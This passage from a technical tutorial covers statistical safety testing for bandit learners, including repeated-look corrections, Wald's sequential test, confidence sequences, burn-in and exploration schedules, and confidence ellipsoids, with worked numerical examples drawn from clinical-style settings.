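Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He illustrated the correction with a lymphoma trial analysed five times. At the last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would have counted as a difference in a single planned test, but the cutoff with five analyses is 0.0158, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. Klim McPherson had published a nearly identical cutoff for ten tests, 1.07%, in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He stressed that a trial's protocol should fix the number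 and timing of the analyses.

A bandit learner with 200 rounds may test 200 times. Dividing the allowed error probability equally among those tests sets the cutoff at 3.5 standard errors, as calculated earlier. In the running example, B then needs about 75 observations instead of 25 for an 80% chance of passing. C needs about 467 instead of 155, which is more than the 200 rounds available. Even if the learner played C in every round, C would have only a 26% chance of passing the final test, compared with 88% for a single planned test. If the guarantee has to cover all four untried actions, that 26% chance falls to 16%.

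Testing less often helps. If the learner tests C only after 25, 50, 100 and 200 observations, at a level of 0.0125 each time, C passes the last test 72% of the time. However, the learner may have to wait a while for the next test, and it plays the default in the meantime.

Simple division and all the methods below remain valid when the number of observations depends on their values, which was the difficulty in the previous section. To see why, imagine that each action has a list of outcomes, written down in advance, and that the learner reads the next entry each time it plays the action. An adaptive learner's choices determine how far down the list it reads, but they don't change the entries. If a lower confidence bound holds at every position on the list at once, it also holds at whatever position the learner has reached. This argument requires each action's outcomes to be independent and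 follow the same distribution throughout.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a test designed for looking at the data after every observation, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific values of the mean. For a safety test, these can be the threshold τ and a clearly safe value τ + δ. The likelihood ratio R is the probability (or probability density) of the data if the mean is τ + δ, divided by the same quantity if the mean is τ. For normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, it satisfies

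ln R = (δ/σ²) · (Σ(Y − τ) − nδ/2),

where the sum runs over the n outcomes Y observed so far. The ratio starts at 1, tends to rise when the action is clearly safe and tends to fall when the action is at or below the threshold. The learner stops as soon as R reaches one of two boundaries:

- The action passes if R ≥ (1 − β)/α.
- The learner rejects the action for good if R ≤ β/(1 − α).

If R is between the boundaries, the learner needs another observation. α is the probability of passing an action at the threshold, and β is the probability of rejecting one at τ + δ. These probabilities are approximate because R usually goes slightly past a boundary. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21.

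Suppose the designer chooses δ = 0.2, which happens to be C's margin. The sequential test then takes about 95 observations of C on average and passes it 80% of the time. A test with a fixed sample size needs 155 observations for the same power. The savings on unsafe actions matter more. The sequential test rejects D after about 26 observations and E after about 13, causing about 39 violations in total, while taking 155 observations of each would cause 310.

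### Test martingales and confidence sequences

A learner can drop the rejection boundary and let an action pass whenever R reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. An action at or below the threshold then has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however long the run.

A betting argument shows why. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on the action being safe, so that R is the gambler's wealth. If the action is unsafe, each bet is at best fair, whatever happened before, so no stopping rule can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1 dollar. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. If the chance of reaching 20 dollars with an unsafe action were above 5%, the expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar, which is impossible. Statisticians call such a wealth process a test martingale, and the general result is Ville's inequality.

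When the learner tests C after every observation with δ = 0.2, C passes within 200 observations about 76% of the time, compared with 88% for a single planned test and 26% for simple division. D has about a 0.01% chance of ever passing. The learner can cover four actions by using a level of 0.0125 for each, which lowers C's chance of passing within 200 observations to about 55%.

The designer has to choose δ without knowing the margins. With δ = 0.5, B passes after about 26 observations on average instead of 39, but C's chance of passing within 200 observations drops to about 43%. A compromise, called the method of mixtures, is to divide the gambler's starting dollar among many values of δ. The combined wealth still comes from bets that are at best fair, so the guarantee still holds.

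The same approach works for yes/no outcomes. If a harm limit of 5% is compared with a harm rate of 1%, each harm-free patient multiplies R by 0.99/0.95, and each harm divides it by 5. An action passes after 73 patients without harm, 113 with one harm or 153 with two. The exact binomial test needs 59, 93 and 124 patients, but its sample size must be fixed in advance. An action with a true harm rate of 1% passes within 113 patients about 72% of the time and within 153 about 84% of the time. Collecting more data can't reduce the chance of passing, although it sometimes does with the exact test.

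A learner can also run such a test against every possible value of the mean and keep those the test hasn't rejected. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true mean. Chugg and Ramdas point out that this is equivalent to having a valid interval whenever the analyst stops, for whatever reason. An action passes when the lower end of its interval reaches τ. In linear models with contexts, the intervals become confidence ellipsoids, which a later section covers.

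Statisticians also call methods of this kind "safe testing", meaning that the error rate stays valid under optional continuation, when an analyst looks at the results and then decides whether to collect more data. The term does not refer to the safety of actions. An ordinary t-test is not safe in this sense, even when it is used to study a drug's side effects.

### Width at 50 and 200 observations

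A bound that holds at every sample size has to be wider than the best bound for a single one. For normal noise with known σ, a mixture gives, to a close approximation,

L = Ȳ − (σ/n) · √((n + ρ) · (2 ln(1/(2α)) + ln((n + ρ)/ρ))),

where ρ determines the sample sizes at which the bound is tightest. With σ = 1, α = 0.05 and ρ = 16, the deduction is 0.40 at 50 observations and 0.20 at 200. A fixed-time bound deducts 0.23 and 0.12, so the price of unlimited looks is a deduction about 1.7 times as large. Simple division over 200 looks deducts 0.49 and 0.25.

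For outcomes between 0 and 1, the test martingale can adapt to the variance. Chugg and Ramdas give a formula by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, whose one-sided version with a constant bet λ is

L = Ȳ − (ln(1/α) + ψ(λ) · Σ(Y − Ŷ)²) / (nλ), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here Ŷ is a prediction of each outcome from the earlier ones, such as their running average. The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1 in advance. If the outcomes vary little, the predictions are good and the deduction is small. The table gives calculated deductions for a standard deviation of 0.2, α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. The last row uses the mixture above with the sample standard deviation in place of σ.

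| Method | Valid for | 50 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | One planned sample size | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| Hoeffding | One planned sample size | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound | One planned sample size | 0.252 | 0.082 |
| Empirical Bernstein confidence sequence | Every sample size | 0.137 | 0.046 |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | Every sample size, approximately | 0.080 | 0.039 |

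The empirical Bernstein sequence lets the test be repeated any number of times, yet it deducts less than the two older finite-sample bounds, which are valid for only one test. At a true margin of 0.1, a single test using the sequence reaches 80% power at about 91 observations, half as many as the older bounds need but over three times as many as the t-test needs. The sequence is therefore a sensible choice even for a single planned test, if the designer wants a finite-sample guarantee.

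Chugg and Ramdas derive a new empirical Bernstein sequence with the method of mixtures. In the same example, its two-sided 95% interval extends about 0.22 to each side at 50 observations and 0.066 at 200. The older formula gives narrower intervals, 0.165 and 0.053, which fits the earlier observation that the new sequence is looser in small samples. The new sequence's simple formula is valid only once enough variation has accumulated, which takes about 190 observations here. Before that, the learner has to compute the interval numerically.

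The new sequence can handle a changing mean. In a simulation with yes/no outcomes, Chugg and Ramdas let the mean drop from 0.8 to 0.2 after about 1,000 observations. Their intervals followed the average of the means so far, while those of the older formula did not. But a safety test needs the current mean, and the average lags behind it. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the average stays above it until about observation 2,000, a thousand observations after the action became unsafe. A learner that expects such changes has to discard old data or test recent data separately.

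Asymptotic confidence sequences don't require known limits or a known σ. Their error rate approaches α as the first look moves later, so they need a burn-in period, which the next section covers. Without one, they can fail badly. For example, if an action's harm rate is exactly at the 5% limit and the learner first looks after two patients, there is a 0.95² ≈ 90% chance that neither patient is harmed. The deduction is then zero, as with the t-test, and the action passes.

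### Presuming that actions are safe

*Learning to be safe, in finite time*, by Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, uses the one-boundary test with the opposite null hypothesis. Its algorithm, the Safety Inspector, keeps every action available until the data show it is unsafe. Each play is either safe or unsafe, so s(a) is the probability that a play of action a is safe. The null hypothesis is that s(a) is at least τ + g, where the designer chooses the gap g, and the alternative is that s(a) is at most τ. After each play, the algorithm updates the likelihood ratio of τ to τ + g, and it discards the action once the ratio reaches 1/α.

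With τ = 0.9 and g = 0.05, an unsafe result doubles the ratio and a safe result multiplies it by 0.947, so it takes about 13 safe results to offset one unsafe result. At α = 0.05, the ratio has to reach 20, which takes at least five unsafe results.

The main theorem states that the algorithm discards every unsafe action with probability one, after a finite expected number of plays. If M actions are unsafe, the expected total number of unsafe plays is at most

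M · (1 + ln(1/α)/D), with D = τ ln(τ/(τ + g)) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − τ − g)).

D is the average growth per play of the log ratio for an action right at the threshold. On average, the algorithm also keeps at least a share 1 − α of the actions with s(a) ≥ τ + g forever. Ordinary bandit algorithms have to keep returning to inferior actions, and the number of these plays grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The Safety Inspector can stop because it only has to sort actions into two groups and accepts losing some safe ones.

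For τ = 0.9, g = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the published bound is 146 plays per unsafe action, but the proof contains an error. It treats the play on which the algorithm discards an action as an average play, although that play always has an unsafe result and so raises the log ratio by ln 2. Correcting this raises the bound to about 179, which is still finite, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds. The longer follow-up, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, contains the same error.

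The simulation had 1,000 actions, with τ = 0.9, g = 0.05 and true values of s(a) drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1, so about half of the actions were unsafe. Averaged over 16 runs, the number of unsafe plays levelled off, as did the share of safe actions the algorithm kept. Most unsafe actions were well below the threshold and were played fewer times than the bound allows. At α = 0.05, the calculated average is between 61 and 76 plays per unsafe action, which still adds up to more than 30,000 unsafe plays.

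Larger values of α and g reduced the number of unsafe plays but made the algorithm discard more safe actions. Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the corrected bound from 179 to 257 plays per unsafe action. Instead reducing the gap from 0.05 to 0.02 raises it to about 1,270.

The algorithm can discard a much larger share of the safe actions than α, because the guarantee covers only actions with s(a) of at least τ + g. In the simulated problem, the log ratio grows on average for any action with s(a) below about 0.928, so the algorithm will eventually discard every safe action with s(a) between 0.90 and 0.928. These make up more than a quarter of all the safe actions.

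*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* shows that the bound on unsafe plays holds however the learner chooses among the remaining actions, so the learner can also pursue reward. But to find all the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of rounds, it must keep a minimum probability of playing each remaining action.

Reversing the null hypothesis changes which error α limits. For the Safety Inspector, α limits the loss of safe actions, which protects reward. If a learner instead starts from a default, α protects the people affected by limiting the chance that an unsafe action passes.

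However, the default-based learner can eventually cause more violations than the Safety Inspector if it keeps exploring. Suppose the default-based learner explores in 10% of rounds, choosing evenly among five actions, one of which has s(a) = 0.8. It plays this action about 4 times in 200 rounds, while the Safety Inspector plays it between 31 and 39 times on average before discarding it. If the default-based learner never stops exploring, it reaches the same number of plays after roughly 1,600 to 1,900 rounds and continues to add violations after that.

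Wald's rejection boundary combines the advantages of both. The learner plays the default until another action passes, and explores each action only until it passes or the test rejects it. With the null hypothesis "unsafe", τ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the test rejects the action with s(a) = 0.8 after an average of 16 to 24 plays. But it also rejects about 20% of the actions with s(a) = 0.95.

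## Burn-in periods and exploration rates

No action can pass a safety test until someone has taken it, usually dozens of times. A learner can collect these first results during a burn-in, a set period before it starts using the test to approve new actions. It can also explore throughout the run by choosing a random action in each round with probability ε, the exploration rate. A burn-in of 20 random rounds is the same as an exploration rate of 100% for 20 rounds and zero afterwards. Either way, some people receive actions that haven't passed the test, and the test's error rate α doesn't cover those rounds.

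### How long a burn-in has to last

A burn-in period brings the test's actual error rate close to the nominal one and gives the test enough data to pass safe actions.

Tests with exact or finite-sample guarantees don't need a burn-in for the first job. For example, the exact binomial test with a 5% harm limit can't pass an action until at least 59 patients have received it without harm, so it has a waiting period built in. Approximate tests need a burn-in, and its length depends on the shape of the outcome distribution. If the outcomes are as skewed as a beta(1,5) distribution, the skewness correction given earlier puts the actual error rate of a nominal 5% t-test below 7% after about 42 observations of an action. For yes/no harms at a 5% limit, the same correction gives very roughly 500 observations.

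Repeated testing requires an even longer burn-in. In the previous section, an asymptotic confidence sequence without a burn-in passed an action whose harm rate was exactly at the 5% limit about 90% of the time. With the same settings and a burn-in of 59 patients, that action has a 4.8% chance of passing the first test. But from 76 patients onwards, the sequence also passes the action if it has caused one harm, and the total chance of a false pass reaches 11%.

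Cho and Kallus (2026), in *Exploration in the Limit*, analyse burn-ins for a related task, finding the action with the highest mean reward. For each action, their algorithm tests the hypothesis that this action is the best. It scores every round with inverse-probability weights, combines the scores into an estimate of how far the action falls short of the others, and computes a lower bound on the shortfall. It eliminates the action once the bound rises above zero, and it stops when one action is left. It may not stop before round t₀, the end of the burn-in. The guarantee is that the probability of choosing the wrong action approaches α or less as t₀ grows:

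limsup P(wrong action) ≤ α as t₀ → ∞.

The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular t₀, such as 50 or 500. It also requires that the sampling probabilities converge and that each stays above a fixed positive minimum. To keep the burn-in from dominating the length of the experiment, Cho and Kallus let it grow as α shrinks, but more slowly than ln(1/α). A designer can't get a specific burn-in length from this condition either. ln(1/α) is only about 3 at α = 0.05 and about 14 at α = 0.000001.

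In their experiments, Cho and Kallus used a burn-in of 100 rounds with α = 0.1. The problems had four or five actions, so each action had 20 to 25 observations by the end of the burn-in if the learner spread its rounds evenly. The error rate never exceeded 2%. When it used contexts, the algorithm needed up to 33% fewer observations than the best competing method that also used them.

The low error rate is weak evidence that 100 rounds are enough, because most runs must have lasted much longer. In the first problem, the two best actions had success rates of 0.50 and 0.45, and telling them apart at a 10% error rate and 80% power takes about 900 observations of each. The competing methods, some of which have exact guarantees, also had error rates of at most 2%. Cho and Kallus warn that their method doesn't guarantee the nominal level in short experiments. They say the approach extends directly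 to identifying actions above a threshold, which is what a safety test does, but the same warning applies to that use.

The second job, getting enough power, usually takes longer. In the running example, C needs 155 observations for an 80% chance of passing, even with an exact test. A learner that divides its allowed error among many tests also gains a little by skipping the early ones, which would almost never pass an action. If it skips the first 100 of 200 tests of C and runs the rest at a level of 0.05/100, the chance that C passes the last one rises from 26% to 32%.

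### What to play in the meantime

The safest burn-in plays only the default. It gives the learner a good estimate of the default's mean, and perhaps of the noise level. Knowing the mean helps if the threshold is relative to the default. But this burn-in provides no information about unrelated actions.

A uniform burn-in collects data by playing all actions equally often, but it causes violations. In the running example, observing each action 25 times takes 125 rounds, 50 of which are violations. After that, B passes the safety test 80% of the time and C 26%. For C to pass 80% of the time as well, the burn-in would need 775 rounds and cause 310 violations. Wald's rejection boundary reduces the number of violations by letting the learner drop D and E early.

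If actions can be mixed and outcomes are linear in the mixture, the learner can instead take small steps from the default, as Khezeli and Bitar propose. The size of the first step depends on how bad the new action could be. Suppose the default has a margin of +0.5 and the learner knows that no action's mean is more than 2 below the threshold. A mixture with a share w of the new action then has a margin of at least 0.5(1 − w) − 2w, so it is safe if w is at most 0.2.

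Small steps are safe, but learning from them is slow. With a share of 0.2, only a fifth of the new action's effect shows up in the outcome, while the noise stays the same. The learner therefore needs 25 times as many observations as with the pure action, or about 3,900 instead of 155 for C. In practice, it can increase the share as its estimates improve, so the total would be lower.

### Adding up the violations

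Now suppose the learner explores throughout the run. In each round, with probability ε, it draws an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it plays an action that has passed the safety test, or the default if none has. Let u be the share of actions that are unsafe.

In an exploration round, the probability of a violation is u. In any other round, a violation requires that the learner's procedure has passed an unsafe action, which happens with probability at most α if the test is valid for data collected this way. The learner decides whether to explore independently of its record, so

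P(violation) ≤ εu + (1 − ε)α.

In the running example, two of the five actions are unsafe, so u = 0.4. With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.040 + 0.045 = 0.085. A learner with a nominal 5% error rate could therefore commit violations in 8.5% of rounds, or 17 out of 200. To keep the total at 5%, the designer has to lower α to (0.05 − 0.04)/0.9 ≈ 0.011.

Exploration at this rate also yields very little data. A run of 200 rounds has 20 exploration rounds on average, or four for each action. The table shows, for several exploration rates, the chance that B and C pass at the end of the run if the total must stay at 5%. The calculation assumes that the noise level is known and that the learner uses only exploratory results.

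| Exploration rate | Test level α that keeps the total at 5% | Exploratory plays per action | B passes | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.032 | 2 | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.011 | 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 12% | 0.002 | 4.8 | 4% | 1% |

More exploration provides more data but requires a stricter test. The best exploration rate for B is about 6%, but B still passes only 13% of the time. At a rate of 12.5%, exploration alone uses up the whole 5%, so no action can ever pass. The learner would cause up to 10 violations while gathering data it can't act on.

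Exploration becomes worthwhile with more rounds. After 2,000 rounds at an exploration rate of 10%, each action has 40 exploratory observations. At a test level of 0.011, B passes 81% of the time and C passes 15% of the time.

These figures assume that the designer knows u. A designer who knows only that the default is safe has to allow for all four other actions being unsafe, which makes u = 0.8. The exploration rate must then stay below 6.25%, which gives at most 2.5 exploratory plays per action in 200 rounds.

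Leaving the default out of the random draw doesn't help much. Each exploration round yields more useful observations on average, but the share of unsafe actions in the draw rises from two fifths to a half. Observing every action once causes two violations either way, one on D and one on E. A 5% limit allows 10 expected violations in 200 rounds, which is enough for at most five observations of each action. The learner can improve on this only by exploring unevenly, for example by dropping actions that already look unsafe.

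### Which guarantees include exploration

The test's α does not cover exploration rounds, and neither do the guarantees of methods that only certify a final choice. For example, Cho and Kallus limit the probability of choosing the wrong action at the end, but they don't restrict which actions the learner plays before then.

Some linear methods have safety guarantees that cover every round. Khezeli and Bitar's per-round guarantee holds whether or not the learner is exploring. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* begins with random exploration, but only among actions that the learner knows in advance to be safe. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (2023) similarly requires every action the learner tries to be safe with probability at least 1 − δₛ, where δₛ is a fixed error probability, although the learner's only goal is to find the best action. All three methods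 rely on linearity, which lets the learner use the results of safe actions to learn about others.

The bound in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* also includes unsafe plays made while learning, but it limits their expected total, not the probability of a violation in any one round.

Two learners with the same nominal 5% may therefore treat people very differently. Anyone comparing their violation rates has to check whether the published figures include exploration rounds.

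### Lowering the exploration rate over time

A learner can explore often at first and less often later. The table compares several schedules in the running example, where t is the round number. The last column counts only violations that exploration causes.

| Exploration rate in round t | Exploratory plays per action in 200 rounds | In 10,000 rounds | Exploratory violations in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
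| 0.1 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 1/√t | 5.4 | 40 | 79 |
| 1/t | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.8ᵗ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1 for 20 rounds, then 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Exploring all five actions once causes two violations under every schedule. The schedule only determines when the learner collects this data and how much it collects.

With a constant exploration rate, each action's sample grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The test eventually classifies every action correctly, except any exactly at the threshold, so unsafe actions almost never pass. But the learner still picks unsafe actions when it explores at random, so its violation rate approaches εu, which is 4% here.

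If the exploration rate falls over time, the violation rate can approach zero. But for the test to keep improving, the exploration rates must add up to infinity over an endless run, so that the learner never stops collecting data on any action. Both 1/√t and 1/t meet this condition, but 1/t is too slow to be useful in practice. Collecting 155 exploratory observations of C takes 7,750 rounds at a constant 10%, about 151,000 rounds at 1/√t, and about e⁷⁷⁴ rounds at 1/t.

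The last two schedules in the table collect a limited amount of data and then stop exploring. If an unsafe action passes the safety test by luck, the learner plays it, sees more results and eventually holds it back, provided that it keeps testing. But the learner never again plays a safe action that failed by bad luck, so it can't correct that mistake. Stopping exploration early therefore mainly reduces long-run reward.

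A decreasing exploration schedule can also break a per-round limit at the start. An exploration rate of 1/√t stays above 12.5% for the first 63 rounds. In each of these rounds, exploration alone violates the threshold with a probability above 5%, however strict the test is. People who arrive early bear most of the risk of collecting data that benefits later arrivals.

The conditions for a valid test also limit the choice of exploration schedule. The weighting method of Hadad and colleagues allows sampling probabilities that fall like 1/√t but not like 1/t. Cho and Kallus require a fixed positive minimum probability for every action, which rules out both. If the learner must always play each of two unsafe actions with a probability of at least 1%, its violation rate can't fall below 2%.

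A learner can tune its exploration schedule during the run instead of fixing it in advance. *Parameterized Exploration* (Clifton, Wu and Laber, 2019) proposes a way to do this in short runs with scarce, noisy data. The exploration rate follows a falling curve with three parameters for its height, timing and steepness. In each round, the learner uses its data to construct many plausible versions of the problem, simulates the remaining rounds with different curves, and picks the curve with the lowest average regret. Averaging over many versions matters because an early estimate may be badly wrong. In preliminary tests with a single estimated model, the learner sometimes explored too little and stuck with poor actions for a long time.

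The method accounts for how many rounds are left. Exploring in the last round is pointless because no later decision can use the result, and in the running example it would still cause a violation 40% of the time.

Clifton and colleagues compared tuned and untuned learners over 50 rounds. Tuning helped when there was little noise. With ten actions, mean rewards between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the tuned ε-greedy learner had an average regret of 0.74, compared with 1.07 to 1.98 for three untuned schedules. At a standard deviation of 1, as in the running example, the advantage disappeared, with a regret of 8.43 for the tuned learner and between 8.35 and 8.80 for the others. With five actions, the tuned learner did slightly worse than all three, though the differences were within about two standard errors. In 50 noisy rounds, the learner probably can't estimate the problem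 well enough to plan its exploration.

Tuning also depends on a good model. In a simulation of 15 patients with type 1 diabetes over 50 rounds, the best untuned schedule earned an average reward of −33.8, where values closer to zero mean better glucose control. Tuning with the correct model improved this to −16.9, and even a simplified, wrong model gave −25.1. A flexible model that could represent the true process, but had much noisier estimates, gave −52.8.

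None of these experiments had a safety constraint, and tuning for reward alone would be risky with one. In the running example, a random draw earns 0.5 per round on average and the default earns 0, because the unsafe actions earn the most. A learner that judges exploration by reward would therefore favor it even when it learns nothing from it. Clifton and colleagues suggest changing the objective to improve the properties of statistical tests. Similarly, a designer could count violations in the simulation and choose the schedule with the lowest regret among those that keep violations within a limit. It is unclear how well this would work with a few dozen observations, since the simulated violations depend on the same uncertain estimates.

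### Keeping enough randomness for a test

Some studies need a conclusion at the end as well as good decisions along the way. *Power Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020) considers health apps that decide whether to send a user a message. The app should learn what suits each user, but the researchers also want to know whether the messages work on average. If the app soon settles on always or never sending them, the researchers will have little data on the other option for comparison.

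Their solution is to keep the probability π of sending a message between two limits. The variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(π(1 − π)), so it is smallest at π = 0.5 and grows without bound as π approaches 0 or 1. To reach the desired power, π(1 − π) has to be at least some value Δ. Solving π(1 − π) = Δ gives the limits

π_min = (1 − √(1 − 4Δ))/2 and π_max = (1 + √(1 − 4Δ))/2.

In the simplest case, with a constant effect d, independent noise of standard deviation σ and n decisions, Δ = cσ²/(nd²). For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, c is 7.85. Suppose σ = 1 and n = 200. An effect of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.157, so the app has to keep π between about 0.2 and 0.8. An effect of 0.2 gives Δ = 0.98, but π(1 − π) can't exceed 0.25, so no assignment of messages provides enough power. The study would need at least 785 decisions to detect an effect that small with the same power.

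Yao and colleagues prove that any learner that stays within the limits reaches at least the desired power as the number of users grows, even if it chooses the least helpful probabilities. Designers can therefore add the limits to an existing algorithm. In one version, the algorithm learns only from rounds in which the limits didn't change its decision, so it learns from the same kind of data as it would without them. If the original algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most R(T), the modified version's is at most R(π_max·T) + (1 − π_max)·T. The second term grows in proportion to T because the app has to keep sending some messages that the algorithm estimates are worse.

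The experiments simulated an app that encourages walking, with 20 users over 90 days. The two randomised algorithms missed the target power of 80% when run without limits. With limits, all three algorithms compared reached about 80% or more, but one lost around 100 steps per user per day as a result. Power was fairly robust to wrong assumptions about the noise, but leaving out an important feature of the treatment effect reduced it to about 40% for one algorithm.

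When the messages had no effect, some false-positive rates were slightly above the nominal 5%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which makes the estimated variance too low. Although there were 1,800 daily decisions, the theory depends on the number of independent users, which was only 20. A test can therefore be inaccurate even after many rounds if the data come from a few people.

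A minimum probability is harmless for walking reminders, but it acts as an exploration rate for a treatment that may be unsafe. If a new drug is unsafe, a π_min of 0.2 causes violations in at least 20% of rounds. To keep violations to 5%, the designer has to set π_min to 0.05 or less. By the formula above, studying an effect of 0.5 then takes about 660 rounds, and studying an effect of 0.2 takes about 4,100.

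### Mixing exploration into a safe baseline

Companies often collect data by following their current policy in most rounds and choosing actions at random in the rest. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) ask whether this makes good use of the exploration that safety allows. Their data-collection policy is fixed in advance and must earn at least a given share of the current policy's expected reward, whatever the actions' mean rewards are. Within that limit, it should make its least likely action as likely as possible, because the action with the least data has the least precise estimate.

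One example has three actions, which the current policy plays with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new policy has to earn at least 80% of the current reward. Since all the reward might come from a single action, it has to play each action at least 80% as often as before. If it otherwise follows the current policy, it can choose uniformly at random up to 45% of the time. At that limit, its probabilities are 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48.

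Zhu and Kveton find a better policy with a method called water-filling. It first reduces each probability to 80% of its original value, giving 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48 and leaving 0.20 to distribute. It then raises the smallest probability until it equals the second smallest, and raises those two together until the 0.20 is used up. The result is 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. The rarest action gets 27% more data than under uniform mixing, with the same guarantee, because uniform mixing gives part of the spare probability to actions that already have plenty of data. Zhu and Kveton prove that no policy that meets the condition gives its rarest action a higher probability.

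This improvement over uniform mixing disappears when the learner has a single default action. If the default needs 95% of the rounds, both methods give each of the other four actions 1.25%. Zhu and Kveton show that uniform mixing does worse only if the current policy uses at least three different probabilities and the safety condition is strict enough.

Their condition also concerns the policy's average reward, so it has the same weakness as the average constraints discussed earlier. If it were applied to the safety outcome in the running example, choosing uniformly among all five actions would satisfy the condition because the average margin is +0.1, even though violations would occur in 40% of rounds.

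A learner that needs to answer a specific question can further reduce the data it needs by exploring only the actions relevant to that question. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) estimates the difference in reward between a current policy and a proposed one. In its example, the current policy plays three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the proposed one plays them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The third action contributes equally to both, so observing its rewards doesn't help estimate the difference. Without a safety condition, the best policy for collecting data never plays the third action and splits its rounds evenly between the other two.

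If each action must keep at least 80% of its current probability, the best probabilities by their criterion are 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. Replacing 20% of the current policy with random choices would require about 40% more observations for the same precision, mostly because it explores too little. With 60% random choices, which the condition would allow, the difference would be only about 4%. Wan and colleagues use the same average notion of safety as Zhu and Kveton.

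How much targeting helps depends on what the designer knows beforehand. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that uniform exploration is the best protection against the worst case if the designer knows neither the rewards nor which policy the data will be used to evaluate. With even rough knowledge, uniform exploration can waste many observations. In their simulation of a choice among 10,000 items, the policy of interest used only the ten best. Collecting data on the ten items with the highest noisy reward estimates gave about the same accuracy with 1,000 observations as uniform exploration did with 100,000.

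In the running example, a doctor might have outside reasons to think B is promising. If the learner spends all 20 exploration rounds on B instead of four on each action, B's chance of passing a 5% test rises from 26% to 72%. But if the doctor is wrong and the chosen drug is unsafe, the learner causes 20 violations during exploration instead of 8.

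## Algorithms that use confidence sets instead of tests

A safety test does not protect the rounds in which the learner explores. In the main alternative, the learner builds a confidence set, a region that contains the unknown parameters with high probability, such as 95%, and plays only actions that would be safe for every parameter value in the region. If the region contains the true values, the learner never plays an unsafe action in any round, even while exploring.

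This only works if playing one action reveals something about the others. Most of these algorithms therefore assume a linear model. Each action, combined with the current context, has a list of d features x, and its mean safety outcome is x′θ, where θ is a list of d unknown weights that all actions share. For example, the features may be the amounts of d drugs in a cocktail.

### Confidence ellipsoids

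The learner estimates the weights by ridge regression, a version of linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, which gives an answer even with very few observations. After n rounds, it computes

V = λI + Σ xx′ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xY,

where the sums run over the past rounds and Y is the observed safety outcome. The region consists of all weight vectors v with

√((v − θ̂)′V(v − θ̂)) ≤ m.

This is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in directions where the learner has plenty of data and wide elsewhere. The radius m usually comes from a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, which Pacchiano and colleagues restate:

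m = σ√(d · ln((1 + nL²/λ)/α)) + √λ · S.

Here σ is the noise scale, L is the greatest possible length of a feature vector, and S is the greatest possible length of θ. The designer must know upper limits on all three in advance. If the linear model is correct and the noise is sub-Gaussian, then with probability at least 1 − α, the ellipsoid contains the true weights after every round, regardless of how the learner chose its actions.

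The lowest mean safety outcome that the region allows for an action with features x is

x′θ̂ − m√(x′V⁻¹x),

and the learner may play the action if this is at least τ. The contextual t-test has the same form, an estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, but its multiplier is much smaller. With 5 weights, 200 observations and α = 0.05, the t-test's multiplier is 1.65. For the ellipsoid, with σ, L, S and λ all equal to 1, it is √(5 · ln(201/0.05)) + 1 = 7.44.

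The ellipsoid's deduction is therefore 4.5 times as large as the t-test's. If the multiplier stayed at 7.44, the ellipsoid would need about 20 times as much data to match the t-test's deduction. Because the multiplier grows slowly with n, it needs about 27 times as much, or 5,400 observations instead of 200.

The next table shows the benefits of the larger multiplier. The first two rows assume that the learner knows the noise level and fixed its actions in advance.

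| What the bound covers | Calculated multiplier |
|---|---|
| One patient and action, one planned sample size | 1.64 |
| All patients and actions, one planned sample size | 3.33 |
| All patients and actions, every round, adaptively chosen data | 6.44 |
| The same, plus an allowance for the bias of ridge regression | 7.44 |

Because the bound covers all actions at once, the learner can search for the most promising one without correcting for selection. It can also use the results so far to choose its next action after every round. For separate actions, dividing α among 200 tests allows this with a multiplier of 3.5, because each action's outcomes can be treated as a list that the learner reads in order. That argument doesn't apply in a linear model, where earlier results influence the features of each new observation.

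The formula is also conservative. If data were collected without regard to earlier results, normally distributed noise would exceed 6.44 standard errors for a single patient in a single round less than once in ten billion times. The actual error rate over 200 rounds is therefore probably far below 5%.

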